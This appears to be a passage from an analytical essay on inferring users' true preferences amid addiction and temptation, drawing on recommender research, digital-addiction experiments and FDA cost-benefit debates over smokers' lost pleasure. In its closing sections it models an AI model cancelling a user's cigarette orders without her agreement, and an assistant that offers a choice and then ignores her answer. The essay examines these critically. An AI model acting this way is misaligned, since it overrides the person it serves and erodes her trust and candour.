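| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |

If the service recommended only the documentary, she would use the other app instead and get 1 unit of enrichment. Recommending only the drama gets her 6. If the service also recommends the clips, she picks them and gets 2. The best recommendation also depends on what she would otherwise do. If she would otherwise go to bed, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, the drama would keep her up, so the service should recommend nothing.

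Anwar and colleagues estimate the two quantities by combining choices with ratings. They assume that people think more about enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. If Dana gives enrichment a weight of 0.8 when rating, she rates the drama at 5.8 and the clips at 3.4, although she would choose the clips. The assumption is plausible because people usually put more thought into ratings, but they may also rate a film highly because they would like to be the kind of person who enjoys it. In simulations and on a public set of film ratings, the method did better than recommenders that ignored temptation. The film ratings can't confirm the estimates of enrichment, however, because nobody observes enrichment directly.

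Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of return visits instead. They work at Meta's AI research laboratory, but the paper is a research proposal, not a description of how Meta's products rank posts. The idea is that a satisfying session brings people back for a long time, while an impulsive one brings them back only briefly. They model visits as a *Hawkes process*, in which each visit temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

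$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[ a_1 r_1 e^{-r_1 (t-t')} + a_2 r_2 e^{-r_2 (t-t')} \right]$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of visits at time $t$, $\mu$ is a base rate, and the sum runs over past visits at times $t'$. A session triggers on average $a_1$ further visits through impulse and $a_2$ through utility, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The two effects fade at rates $r_1$ and $r_2$. Agarwal and colleagues set $r_1$ to 4 and $r_2$ to 1 in their main simulations. If we measure time in days, 2 percent of the visits triggered through impulse come more than a day after the session, compared with 37 percent of those triggered through utility.

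Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits reveals both a fast component and a slow one. One condition is that what the service shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, although real recommenders usually update as people use them. The proof doesn't establish that the slow component is utility. That is an assumption, and the method's conclusions about what users value depend mostly on it. Nicotine cravings can also bring people back for years. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addictive behavior, and they tested the method only on simulated users. A service that applied it to someone with a lasting compulsion could mistake the compulsion for deep satisfaction.

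Some companies already measure benefit by whether people return over the long term. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) describe a recommender at Spotify, the audio streaming service. They report that services in the industry commonly show people whatever they are most likely to engage with briefly. Their system also predicts on how many of the next 60 days a listener will return to a podcast, album or playlist. This is a better measure than a single click because it excludes things that people try once and dislike, but it would also give Dana's daily cigarettes a perfect score of 60. The link to satisfaction rests on the hypothesis that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form listening habits.

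### Paying people to use their phones less

Researchers have to change people's use of digital services to find out how much of it is unwanted. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave a randomly chosen group a feature for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and most people in this group could not override a limit immediately.

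The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After they ended, participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit formation, which Becker and Murphy's consumption stock would also predict.

Participants' behavior before the payments fits rational addiction less well. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so someone who planned ahead would have cut down early, as they would before an announced price rise. Participants cut down early by only 12 percent as much as the model predicts for people who fully account for their habits, and possibly not at all. Yet they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on that knowledge.

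The time limits are evidence of self-control problems. They reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks, although nobody paid participants to set them. In the final weeks, 78 percent of the group still had limits that restricted their use. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which a rational addict would not do. Participants kept their limits for months, which makes it less likely that they set them out of politeness or confusion, as people sometimes do with commitments. People in the control group also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use, which suggests that participants were slightly naive.

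Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is larger than the effect of the limits because extra use today strengthens the habit, which increases later use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to incentives and how habits fade. The participants had also chosen to join the study, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideal.

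Some of the persistence may come from the apps instead of the users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from the behavior the campaign caused and changed what it showed people, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign. Three weeks of lower use could similarly have changed participants' feeds in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. If so, an analyst who attributed all of the later reduction to habit would overestimate how habit-forming the apps are. More generally, a preference learner may treat behavior it helped to cause as independent evidence of what someone values.

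An average of 31 percent is also a poor guide to any one person. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones. A service that cut everyone's use by a third would wrongly override what many of them want.

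A service can benefit people overall even when some of their use is unwanted. The brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at \$4.62 per person over three weeks, or about \$20 billion a year for all American social media users. It also cites estimates that a single platform provides benefits worth between \$50 billion and more than \$300 billion a year. Participants who received the payments reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

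### What users say about their feeds

Time limits show how much people want to use a service, but not which posts they want to see. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking of posts with users' stated preferences. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

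The comparison with recent tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Relative to the recent tweets, Twitter's engagement ranking increased expressions of anger by 0.47 standard deviations and hostility toward the reader's political opponents by 0.24. By their own answers, users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Yet earlier randomized experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, so an analyst who relied on time spent would conclude that users preferred the engagement ranking.

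Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The gap between participants' answers and their behavior is good evidence that engagement doesn't capture something they care about. Some participants may have enjoyed hostile tweets but been ashamed to tell a researcher so, though they had little reason to worry about social approval when answering questions about dozens of individual tweets.

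### Time limits and AI assistants

Phone makers give users some control over their use, but Allcott and colleagues note in their brief that most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let people override a limit immediately. Someone who sets a 30-minute limit and dismisses it every evening might have changed her mind for a good reason, or might be doing what she set the limit to prevent.

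A short delay could help to tell these apart. In the experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. Suppose another half hour of videos gives Dana 6 units of pleasure and 10 units of tiredness the next day, the same values as in the example of the present-biased smoker's cigarette. Continuing immediately is worth +1 to her, so she dismisses the limit. If she has to wait long enough that the pleasure no longer counts as immediate, continuing is worth −2 and she stops. If she were waiting for a message from her sister, she would extend the limit despite the delay. An assistant could learn more from her choice after a delay than from many dismissed reminders, and she would still make the final decision.

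Conversational AI assistants are harder to evaluate by use, because good help can lead people to use them less. Suppose Dana asks an assistant for a plan to quit smoking. If the plan works, she has no reason to ask again, and a measure based on return visits would count the conversation as a failure. A chatbot she talks to for two hours every night would score well whether it comforted her or kept her from calling her friends. A long conversation can also mean the answers were bad and she had to keep rephrasing the question.

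Experiments on social media can't show how much chatbot use is unwanted. Allcott and colleagues collected their data in 2020, before chatbots were widely used. Researchers could repeat their design by paying people to talk to a chatbot less for a few weeks, offering them limits, and comparing predicted with actual use. Comparing heavy users with light users would not be enough, because heavy users might have been lonelier to begin with.

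Legal duties could reduce the incentive to maximize use. Benthall and Shekman list duties that scholars have proposed for AI assistants, including avoiding conflicts of interest, being open about what the system optimizes, and asking users for enough input. These duties would help if an assistant kept Dana talking because its developer earned money from each message. They would do less to prevent the mistake of Kleinberg and colleagues' party host, who keeps refilling the bowl despite being loyal to the guests.

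### What carries over from drugs

Psychiatrists recognize some addictions that don't involve drugs. Both main diagnostic manuals include gambling disorder, as Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*. The World Health Organization's manual also includes gaming disorder. The American manual lists gaming disorder only as a condition for further study and doesn't include social media addiction as an official diagnosis. According to Eken and colleagues, behavioral and drug addictions share features such as strong reactions to cues, loss of control and frequent relapse. They add that unpredictable rewards, as in gambling and online games, can make a behavior especially persistent.

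The experiments partly support the comparison. People form habits with social media, use it more than they planned to, and pay for help using it less. A notification can act as a cue, like the shopping assistant's reminder at eight each evening.

Unlike a cigarette, which is much the same every evening, a feed changes with each visit. Dana may value messages from friends and regret the videos that follow them, so an assistant needs to ask about particular content and features instead of the whole app. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest a useful test for features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. By this test, a feature is engaging if users deciding in advance would choose to have it, and addictive if they wouldn't. Courts are beginning to consider such features. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their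 platforms and awarded \$6 million in damages. The verdict concerned legal responsibility, so it isn't evidence of how much of other people's use is unwanted.

The harm from watching videos also takes a different form, because much of it comes from lost time and depends on what else the person could have done. An hour of videos on a long train journey may do Dana almost no harm, while the same hour before an exam could do her a lot. An assistant can't infer this harm from the app's own records, because they don't show what she gave up.

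Social media also has *network effects*, meaning that its value to one person depends on how many others use it. Bursztyn and colleagues, cited in the brief, found that users report a benefit from social media when they consider only their own access, but that the overall effect is negative once the harm to people who don't use it is counted. Suppose all of Dana's friends make their plans on an app. Using it is worth 2 units to her, and being the only one without it is worth −3. If nobody used it, her friends would call each other instead, and her evenings would be worth 4.

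Dana is right to use the app, and she also sincerely wishes it didn't exist. An analyst who knew only about self-control problems might take her complaint as a sign of present bias and block the app for her, which would leave her 5 units worse off. The analyst could distinguish her situation from present bias by offering her two commitments. She would refuse a block on her own phone alone but accept one that also applied to all her friends, whereas a sophisticated present-biased user would want a block even if nobody else had one. Some American parents already make collective commitments through a pledge called Wait Until 8th. They promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, but the promise takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

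## How US tobacco regulators counted smokers' lost pleasure

In the United States, federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of any major regulation. After the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained authority over cigarettes in 2009, its economists had to decide whether to count the pleasure that smokers lose by quitting. They have used several observation models, and for one rule the choice of model could determine whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

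### What a smoker loses by quitting

Economists measure the loss as lost *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what she pays. Suppose Dana would pay up to \$14 for one pack of cigarettes a week, \$12 for a second, \$10 for a third and \$8 for a fourth. At \$9 a pack, she buys three. She pays \$27 for packs that are worth \$36 to her, so her surplus is \$9.

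If she is rational and fully informed, the \$36 already allows for the damage to her health. Suppose she would pay \$20 to avoid the harm from each pack. The pleasure of three packs is then worth $36 + 60 = 96$ dollars to her. If a rule makes her quit, she avoids \$60 of harm and keeps the \$27 she spent on cigarettes, but loses \$96 of pleasure. She is \$9 worse off, which is the surplus she had before.

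The FDA's economists started from the health gain and subtracted an *offset*, the share of that gain that lost pleasure cancels. If Dana is rational, the lost pleasure minus the money saved is \$69, so the offset is 115 percent of the \$60 health gain. If she gives the harm half its weight, the same purchases imply less pleasure, $36 + 30 = 66$ dollars, and quitting benefits her.

| Share of the harm she takes into account | Lost pleasure minus money saved | Offset | Effect of quitting |
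|---|---|---|---|
| All | \$69 | 115% | Loses \$9 |
| Half | \$39 | 65% | Gains \$21 |
| None | \$9 | 15% | Gains \$51 |

Dana buys three packs a week in every row. In Gruber and Koszegi's model, the share in the first column is $\beta$, the weight a present-biased smoker gives to later harm. A smoker who is barely willing to buy has no surplus, so the offset equals $\beta$.

### The FDA's changing figures

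*Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Levy, Norton and Smith, 2016) traces how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated smokers' lost pleasure. In 1995, when the FDA tried to restrict minors' access to cigarettes, it left out lost pleasure because adults could go on smoking. In 2010, when it proposed graphic warnings on cigarette packs, it halved its estimate of smokers' health gains to account for lost pleasure, citing work by the economist David Cutler. Health charities called this reduction "wholly improper and inappropriate", and an economist hired by tobacco companies called the method arbitrary.

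| FDA analysis | Offset to smokers' health gains |
|---|---|
| Graphic warnings, proposed 2010 | 50% |
| Graphic warnings, final 2011 | 10 to 93% |
| Extension to cigars and e-cigarettes, proposed 2014 | 67 to 84% |
| Extension to cigars and e-cigarettes, final 2016 | Not estimated |

Some people disagree about the agency's figure because they are describing different versions of its rules, but accounts of the same version also differ a little. Cutler, Jessup and colleagues (2015), in *Valuing Regulations Affecting Addictive or Habitual Goods*, give the 2011 range as 10 to 90 percent, with a best guess of 50, and say the FDA based its approximation on an estimate from Gruber and Koszegi. According to Levy and colleagues, the agency also cited work by Bernheim and Rangel and by Gul and Pesendorfer as reasons to doubt that smokers are fully rational. It then varied how much of the lost surplus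 to count, which produced the wide range.

The 2011 analysis also included a second method that didn't require choosing an offset. The FDA looked at how much smokers would pay for programs that help them quit, and took this as the net benefit of quitting. The resulting benefits were lower than the agency's upper estimate of the rule's costs.

That method works only if smokers know how much they need the help. Suppose quitting is worth \$10,000 to Dana, and a program would raise her chance of success from 10 percent to 30 percent, which makes the program worth \$2,000 to her. If she believes her chance is 60 percent on her own and 70 percent with the program, she will pay at most \$1,000. Cutler and colleagues report that 63 percent of smokers in one survey thought they would be somewhat or very likely to succeed if they tried to quit, but only 5 to 10 percent of attempts succeed. A smoker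 could also be unwilling to pay much for a program because she doesn't gain much by quitting, and it is impossible to tell from payments alone which explanation is right.

The courts never settled the question. In 2012 a federal appeals court blocked the warnings because it found that the FDA had not shown they would reduce smoking, so it did not need to consider the offset. The agency later used *break-even* analysis, which calculates how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs, for cigars and e-cigarettes in 2016 and then for a new set of warnings. *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020) calculates that the new warnings would justify their costs if the information were worth about one cent per pack. This method avoids putting a value on lost pleasure, but leaves readers to judge whether the benefits are large enough.

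### Counting almost none of the loss, or most of it

In a 2015 commentary, the economists Frank Chaloupka, Jonathan Gruber and Kenneth Warner argued that the FDA should not count lost pleasure as a cost. Chaloupka had earlier suggested capping that cost at 10 percent of smokers' health gains. They gave two reasons for treating smoking as irrational: most smokers started young, and most regret starting.

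Neither reason shows that an adult smoker would lose nothing by quitting. Even if she regrets starting, years of smoking may have changed what she enjoys, as Cutler and colleagues point out in a version of their study for the US health department.

The argument is stronger for people who never start smoking because of a rule. Cutler and colleagues assign these people no loss, because they never develop a taste for cigarettes and can get as much satisfaction from other things. A rational starter of the kind Orphanides and Zervos describe would lose the expected value of her gamble, but that was only 0.4 units in the earlier example.

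At the other extreme, the government economists Elizabeth Ashley, Clark Nardinelli and Rosemarie Lavaty estimated that lost pleasure cancels at least two thirds of the health gain. The economist Kip Viscusi, in a comment that tobacco companies paid him to write, argued that smokers know the risks and may even overestimate them. Levy and colleagues agree that people are mostly aware of the risks, but add that people may underestimate how hard it is to quit. But a smoker can know the risks and still be present-biased, and so not be rational in the sense that a high offset requires.

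Graphic warnings raise the same question as the reminders discussed earlier. If a warning repeats public information and still makes Dana quit, either she had not taken all of it into account, as Levy and colleagues point out, or the picture made her cigarettes less enjoyable. In the second case, the warning also takes pleasure away from people who keep smoking.

### Better-informed smokers as a benchmark

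Cutler and colleagues try to measure the value of smoking from the choices of smokers who are more likely to choose well. They compare two such groups with other smokers. The first group doesn't smoke within half an hour of waking. Smoking that early is a common sign of dependence. This group makes up 56 percent of smokers and averages 152 packs a year, compared with 327 for dependent smokers. The second group is college graduates aged 30 to 45, who began smoking after the risks were well known. They average 162 packs a year, compared with 250 for other smokers over 30.

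The researchers treat the benchmark group's demand as the true value of smoking for everyone. They use estimates of how smokers respond to prices to calculate that a pack would have to cost about \$14 less for the less dependent smokers to smoke as much as the dependent ones. In one version of the calculation, each pack does \$80 of harm and sells for \$5.43. The last pack a dependent smoker buys is therefore worth about $80 + 5.43 - 14$, or \$71, to her by the benchmark group's standards. Multiplying the unrounded value by 327 packs gives a loss of about \$23,400 in the first year after she quits.

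In the same version, a 35-year-old who quits gains health worth \$669,400 over a lifetime. If the loss of pleasure lasts only one year, it offsets 4 percent of that gain. If the loss falls to half in the second year and a quarter in every later year, it offsets 24 percent. Other assumptions about the value of health give similar results, and Cutler and colleagues summarize the offset as 20 to 25 percent when some loss continues.

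These low offsets depend more on how quickly the loss fades than on the choice of benchmark. At \$80 a pack, the 327 packs would have done about \$26,000 of harm, so the first year's loss of pleasure is nearly as large as the harm avoided. The calculation also treats every pack as worth only as much as the one the smoker valued least, although a smoker who quits entirely gives up the packs she valued most too. Counting each pack at its own value, with the straight demand curve the researchers assume, would raise the first-year loss to about \$27,600.

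Much of the loss should fade, because withdrawal does. Cutler and colleagues also take the number of failed attempts to quit as a sign that many people smoke mainly to avoid withdrawal. But the lasting loss of one quarter is an assumption. A person who smoked to relieve a lasting problem, as Marta uses her painkiller, might lose nearly as much in the tenth year after quitting as in the first.

The benchmark also assumes that the two groups of smokers have the same tastes. Some dependent smokers may smoke more because they enjoy it more, in which case the method understates their loss. The method would overstate the loss if the benchmark smokers are biased too, which is possible because a college degree doesn't prevent present bias. An assistant could compare Dana's purchases with those of less dependent smokers, but it would have to assume that they value a cigarette as she would if she were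 choosing well.

### Why no single offset is right

Levy and colleagues reject both ignoring lost pleasure and searching for one correct offset. They propose drawing two demand curves, one for what smokers actually buy and one for what they would buy if they were rational and fully informed. Suppose that bias makes a smoker willing to pay $b$ dollars too much for each pack, and the government imposes a tax of $t$ dollars. With straight demand curves, and leaving aside the tax revenue,

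$$\text{offset} = \frac{t}{2b}$$

If $b$ is \$10, a tax of \$2 gives an offset of 10 percent. This tax removes only the packs that the smoker was barely willing to buy. A larger tax also removes packs that she values more. The offset reaches 50 percent at \$10, where the tax exactly corrects the bias, and 100 percent at \$20, beyond which the tax does her more harm than good.

The formula assumes that the smoker takes none of the harm into account, so the bias equals the whole health cost. If each pack did \$20 of harm and she already allowed for half of it, the \$10 tax would still be ideal, but the offset would be 75 percent. Economics for Health (2012) objects in its slides that the FDA's 50 percent offset assumes fully informed and fully rational smokers. In this model, though, 50 percent is the offset for people who ignore the harm completely and face a tax that corrects their mistake.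 Fully rational smokers would be worse off with any tax.

Regulators need to know $b$ to use the method, but Levy and colleagues acknowledge that no empirical test clearly separates rational from partly rational smoking. They suggest estimating the bias from the effects of warnings, from well-being data, from consumers who seem unbiased, or from models like Gruber and Koszegi's. The estimated loss also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If a tax cut smoking in half, a curved demand function that fits typical estimates would give a loss about one third smaller than a straight line would.

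### The proposed limit on nicotine

On January 16, 2025, the FDA proposed a limit on nicotine in cigarettes and certain other smoked tobacco products. The limit would be 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco, according to a briefing by the research center CAsToR (2025). The agency aimed to make cigarettes minimally addictive or nonaddictive.

The accompanying economic analysis, FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, counts two costs to smokers, withdrawal and the time spent looking for substitutes, at roughly \$1.4 billion each. It discusses lost consumer surplus at length but gives no figure, and doesn't say whether smokers would gain or lose on balance. Its reasons include the two that Chaloupka, Gruber and Warner gave, and the difficulty of separating enjoyment of smoking from the need to avoid withdrawal.

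Experiments with low-nicotine cigarettes illustrate this last difficulty. The FDA cites studies in which people liked cigarettes less as the nicotine level fell, which suggests that much of their enjoyment comes from nicotine. But in other studies, participants gave higher ratings to cigarettes they believed contained nicotine, whatever the actual content. Some people keep smoking low-nicotine cigarettes. They may like the taste or the ritual, or they may have learned to find the taste and feel of smoking rewarding through years of nicotine use.

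The agency argues that no reasonable estimate of lost pleasure would change its conclusion. It values the rule's benefits at \$30.6 trillion over 40 years and its costs at about \$58 billion. (One footnote gives the costs as \$1.58 billion, which conflicts with the analysis's summary.) About \$1.7 trillion of the benefits comes from preventing deaths from secondhand smoke and doesn't depend on how much smokers enjoy smoking, so the benefits would exceed the costs even if lost pleasure canceled smokers' entire health gain.

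That argument holds for any offset up to 100 percent, but a fully rational smoker's offset is higher. If the rest of the \$30.6 trillion went to smokers, an offset above about 106 percent would reverse the FDA's conclusion, and the rational Dana's offset was 115 percent. A rational smoker might lose much less under this rule than in that example, because she could switch to e-cigarettes, nicotine patches or low-nicotine cigarettes. Still, the FDA's conclusion depends on rejecting the fully rational model or on those substitutes being good enough.

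The rule's prospects are uncertain for other reasons. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Files Comment Letter on FDA’s Nicotine Yield Proposed Rule* (2025) recommends withdrawing it because it would harm small businesses such as tobacco farms and shops. In March 2026, the FDA's summary page still described the limit as a proposal.

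## Weighing the evidence against the cost of each error

The FDA's economists had to choose one offset for millions of smokers, but Dana's assistant has to decide about only one person and can learn much more about her than what she buys. It can give each theory of her smoking a probability rather than settle on one, update the probabilities as signals come in, and compare how each action would affect her under each theory.

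The table shows what the simplest version of each theory predicts, and which theories each signal separates.

| Signal | Rational addiction | Present bias | Temptation preferences | Hot mode | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes every evening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Regrets starting | Yes, if unlucky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Pays to block tomorrow's cigarettes | No | Only if sophisticated | Yes | Yes | Rational addiction from the rest, except naive smokers |
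| Accepts a penalty for smoking | No | Only if sophisticated | No | No | Sophisticated present bias from the rest |
| Pays to remove a pack she is sure not to open | No | No | Yes | No | Temptation preferences from the rest |
| Refuses cigarettes when cues are absent | Only if cues raise their value | Less likely | Less likely | Yes | Hot mode from most of the rest |
| Stops if the price rises during a craving | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Hot mode from the rest |
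| Says last night's cigarette was worth it | Yes | No | Yes, given the pack | No | Present bias and hot mode from the other two |
| Stays too optimistic about quitting | No | Only if naive | No | No | Naive present bias from the rest |
| Orders tomorrow's cigarettes today | Yes | No | No | No | Rational addiction from the rest |

A smoking record and regret about starting are the easiest signals to collect, but they are nearly useless for inferring what a smoker values. Naive present-biased smokers are the hardest to recognize because, like rational addicts, they respond to prices and won't pay to block their own access to cigarettes.

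Ordering a day ahead is the one choice in the table that separates naive smokers from rational ones. Bernheim and Rangel suggest filling prescriptions for an addictive substance the day after the order, so that people can get it only by planning ahead. If cigarettes were available only this way, Dana wouldn't order on Monday, when Tuesday's cigarette is worth −2 to her, but Omar would, because it is worth 0.7 to him. The test works less well if Dana can also walk to a corner shop, or if she places her orders during cravings.

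### Updating on three signals

Suppose the assistant starts by giving equal probability to three theories: that Dana is a rational addict, that she is present-biased, and that cues trigger her smoking. It then observes three signals, with these invented probabilities under each theory:

| Signal | Rational | Present-biased | Cue-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a costly commitment | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
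| Refuses when cues are absent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Regrets starting | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Even smokers with a self-control problem usually decline the commitment here, as most did in the Philippine experiment. If the signals are independent under each theory, the assistant can multiply down each column:

$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.007, \qquad 0.30 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.072, \qquad 0.30 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.192$$

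Dividing each product by their total, 0.271, gives probabilities of about 0.03, 0.27 and 0.71.

Now suppose the assistant can cancel Dana's cigarette orders without her agreement. As in the earlier examples, she gains 4 units if she is present-biased and 8 if cues trigger her smoking. If she is a rational addict, she loses 10 units, 2 from missing the net pleasure of the cigarette and 8 from being overruled and no longer being able to rely on her phone.

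| Evidence | Rational | Present-biased | Cue-triggered | Expected value of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| Regrets starting | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | +1.1 |
| Declines the commitment | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.47 |
| All three signals | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.71 | +6.5 |
| Declines the commitment, but shows the other two signals | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.60 | +3.9 |

Declining the commitment is weak evidence of rational addiction, but enough to reverse the decision. The expected loss from wrongful override is then $0.40 \times 10$, or about 4.0, while the expected loss from wrongful endorsement is $0.30 \times 4 + 0.30 \times 8$, or about 3.6. When the other two theories are equally likely, overriding is worthwhile only if the probability of rational addiction is below 0.375.

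The decision depends just as much on the 8 units of loss assigned to being overruled. Without them, a rational addict would lose only 2 units, and overriding would have an expected value of +2.8 even after Dana had declined the commitment.

### Where the calculation misleads

An assistant that treats related signals as independent will become overconfident. If Dana says ten times that she regrets starting, she may only be repeating one opinion. An assistant that counts ten separate signals lowers the probability of rational addiction to 0.12 and puts the value of overriding at +4.1.

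Different signals can also have a common cause. Suppose the 5 percent of rational addicts who accept the commitment do so to please someone. They will probably express regret and turn down cigarettes in front of others for the same reason. If all of them express regret and 90 percent refuse when cues are absent, the product for rational addiction is 0.045 instead of 0.007. The value of overriding after all three signals is then 4.4 instead of 6.5.

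The likelihoods are guesses. In the gym experiment, some people accepted contracts to exercise less, which suggests that 0.05 may be much too low a probability of people accepting commitments they don't need. If the true probability is 0.30, accepting the commitment is no evidence, and the value of overriding is 4.6.

Leaving out a theory can do more damage than getting a number wrong. Suppose a rational smoker of the kind Laibson describes refuses when cues are absent with probability 0.8 and regrets starting with probability 0.7. She might also accept the commitment with probability 0.30, to weaken the bar's effect on her later. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.168, nearly as high as the product for cue-triggered mistakes. If the assistant adds this theory with the same prior as the others, and overriding also makes such a smoker 10 units worse off, the value of overriding falls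 from 6.5 to 0.17.

A person may also fit different theories at different times. Bernheim and Rangel simulated a smoker who smokes deliberately for years, tries to abstain as his health declines, and then alternates between deliberate smoking and attempts to stop. Suppose cues trigger Dana's smoking on four evenings a week, and on the other three she smokes for good reasons. Blocking every cigarette is worth $4 \times 8 - 3 \times 10 = +2$ a week, but blocking only those triggered by cues is worth 32. The assistant therefore needs to estimate the probability that cues are triggering her smoking on each evening, which is much harder than estimating a single probability for Dana.

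### Asking, offering a limit and blocking

The assistant can also choose an action that does little harm if its theory is wrong. Suppose it offers Dana a limit on her orders that she can decline, and that smokers accept it as often as they accept the commitment. If the limit has the same effect as a block on those who accept, the three options compare as follows:

| Action | Rational | Present-biased | Cue-triggered | Value at equal priors | Can she undo it? |
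|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what she wants | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0, plus information | Nothing to undo |
| Offer a limit | −0.5 | +1.2 | +2.4 | +1.0 | Yes, by declining it or canceling a day ahead |
| Block her orders | −10 | +4 | +8 | +0.7 | No |

Before the assistant has any evidence, offering a limit is better than blocking, even though most smokers would decline the offer. The −0.5 probably overstates the offer's harm to rational addicts, since one who accepted by mistake could cancel the limit. But once Dana has expressed regret and refused cigarettes when no cues were present, blocking is worth 4.6 and the offer only 1.7, because 70 percent of smokers with a self-control problem would turn it down.

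The calculation leaves out what the assistant could learn. If it asks whether last night's cigarette was worth it, a misleading answer does no harm until the assistant acts on it. But if it blocks Dana's orders, it loses the evidence that might have shown it was wrong. Benthall and Shekman advise against continuing to train a system's model of its users' interests on data from the system's own operation, because the system could manipulate the data. Their example of a protective measure that is easy to reverse is an email provider keeping messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident.

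If Dana declines the limit after showing the other two signals, the calculation still favors blocking, at +3.9. An assistant that followed the calculation would offer her a choice and then ignore her answer. Once she realized this, she would have a reason to stop telling the assistant about her regrets, and the signals would become less reliable.

### Which of her choices should count

The gain of 4 for a present-biased smoker comes from the long-run criterion. Judged by Dana's preferences on Tuesday evening, removing the cigarette lowers Dana's utility by 1 unit. Replacing +4 with −1 changes the value of overriding at equal priors from +0.67 to −1, so the assistant has to decide which self's utility counts.

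Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set out the choice-based definition of welfare mentioned earlier, which doesn't require choosing between selves. One option is better than another if the person chooses it consistently:

$$x \, P^{*} \, y \quad \text{if she never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available}$$

The comparison covers all the circumstances in which she might choose. *Ancillary conditions* are features of those circumstances, such as the time of the choice, that can affect what she chooses but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to her welfare.

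Suppose again that Dana has a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a cigarette causes 10 units of later harm. If it gives her 4 units of pleasure, she rejects it both the day before and in the evening, so abstaining is better. If it gives her 12, she chooses it both times, so smoking is better. If it gives her 6, she plans to abstain but then smokes, so the criterion doesn't rank the two options. Omar chooses to smoke both times, so by this criterion, taking away his cigarettes makes him worse off.

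Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle and no other criterion that respects every choice can settle more cases. But the criterion can't settle many of the cases that matter to an assistant. For example, if the analyst treats the reminder at eight in the evening as an ancillary condition, the effect of the reminder by itself is always ambiguous.

To settle more cases, an analyst has to set some choices aside. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone chooses one thing when he hears the options described, and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that he is blind, we should rely on the choice he made after hearing everything. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made under suspect conditions like these and contradicts the person's choices under better ones.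 For addiction, they would exclude choices made in the presence of drug cues and rely on other choices, such as commitments.

If cues distort Dana's judgment, this rule excludes her choices at the bar and keeps her refusals at the office, so abstaining is better. If she is present-biased and understands the harm, the rule excludes none of her choices.

Letting Dana decide which of her choices should count raises a problem because she has to answer at some particular time. If she answers at her desk, she is making another choice at a distance from the cigarette, and it is disputed whether distance improves her judgment. Asking her which of her answers at different times should count leads to the same kind of regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's theory.

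Counting choices doesn't work either. On every day but one, Dana prefers to abstain on Tuesday, which favors the long-run criterion. But if we count how often she actually faces each kind of choice, her evening choices may outnumber the others. Bernheim and Rangel add that a person may decide best in a situation that rarely arises.

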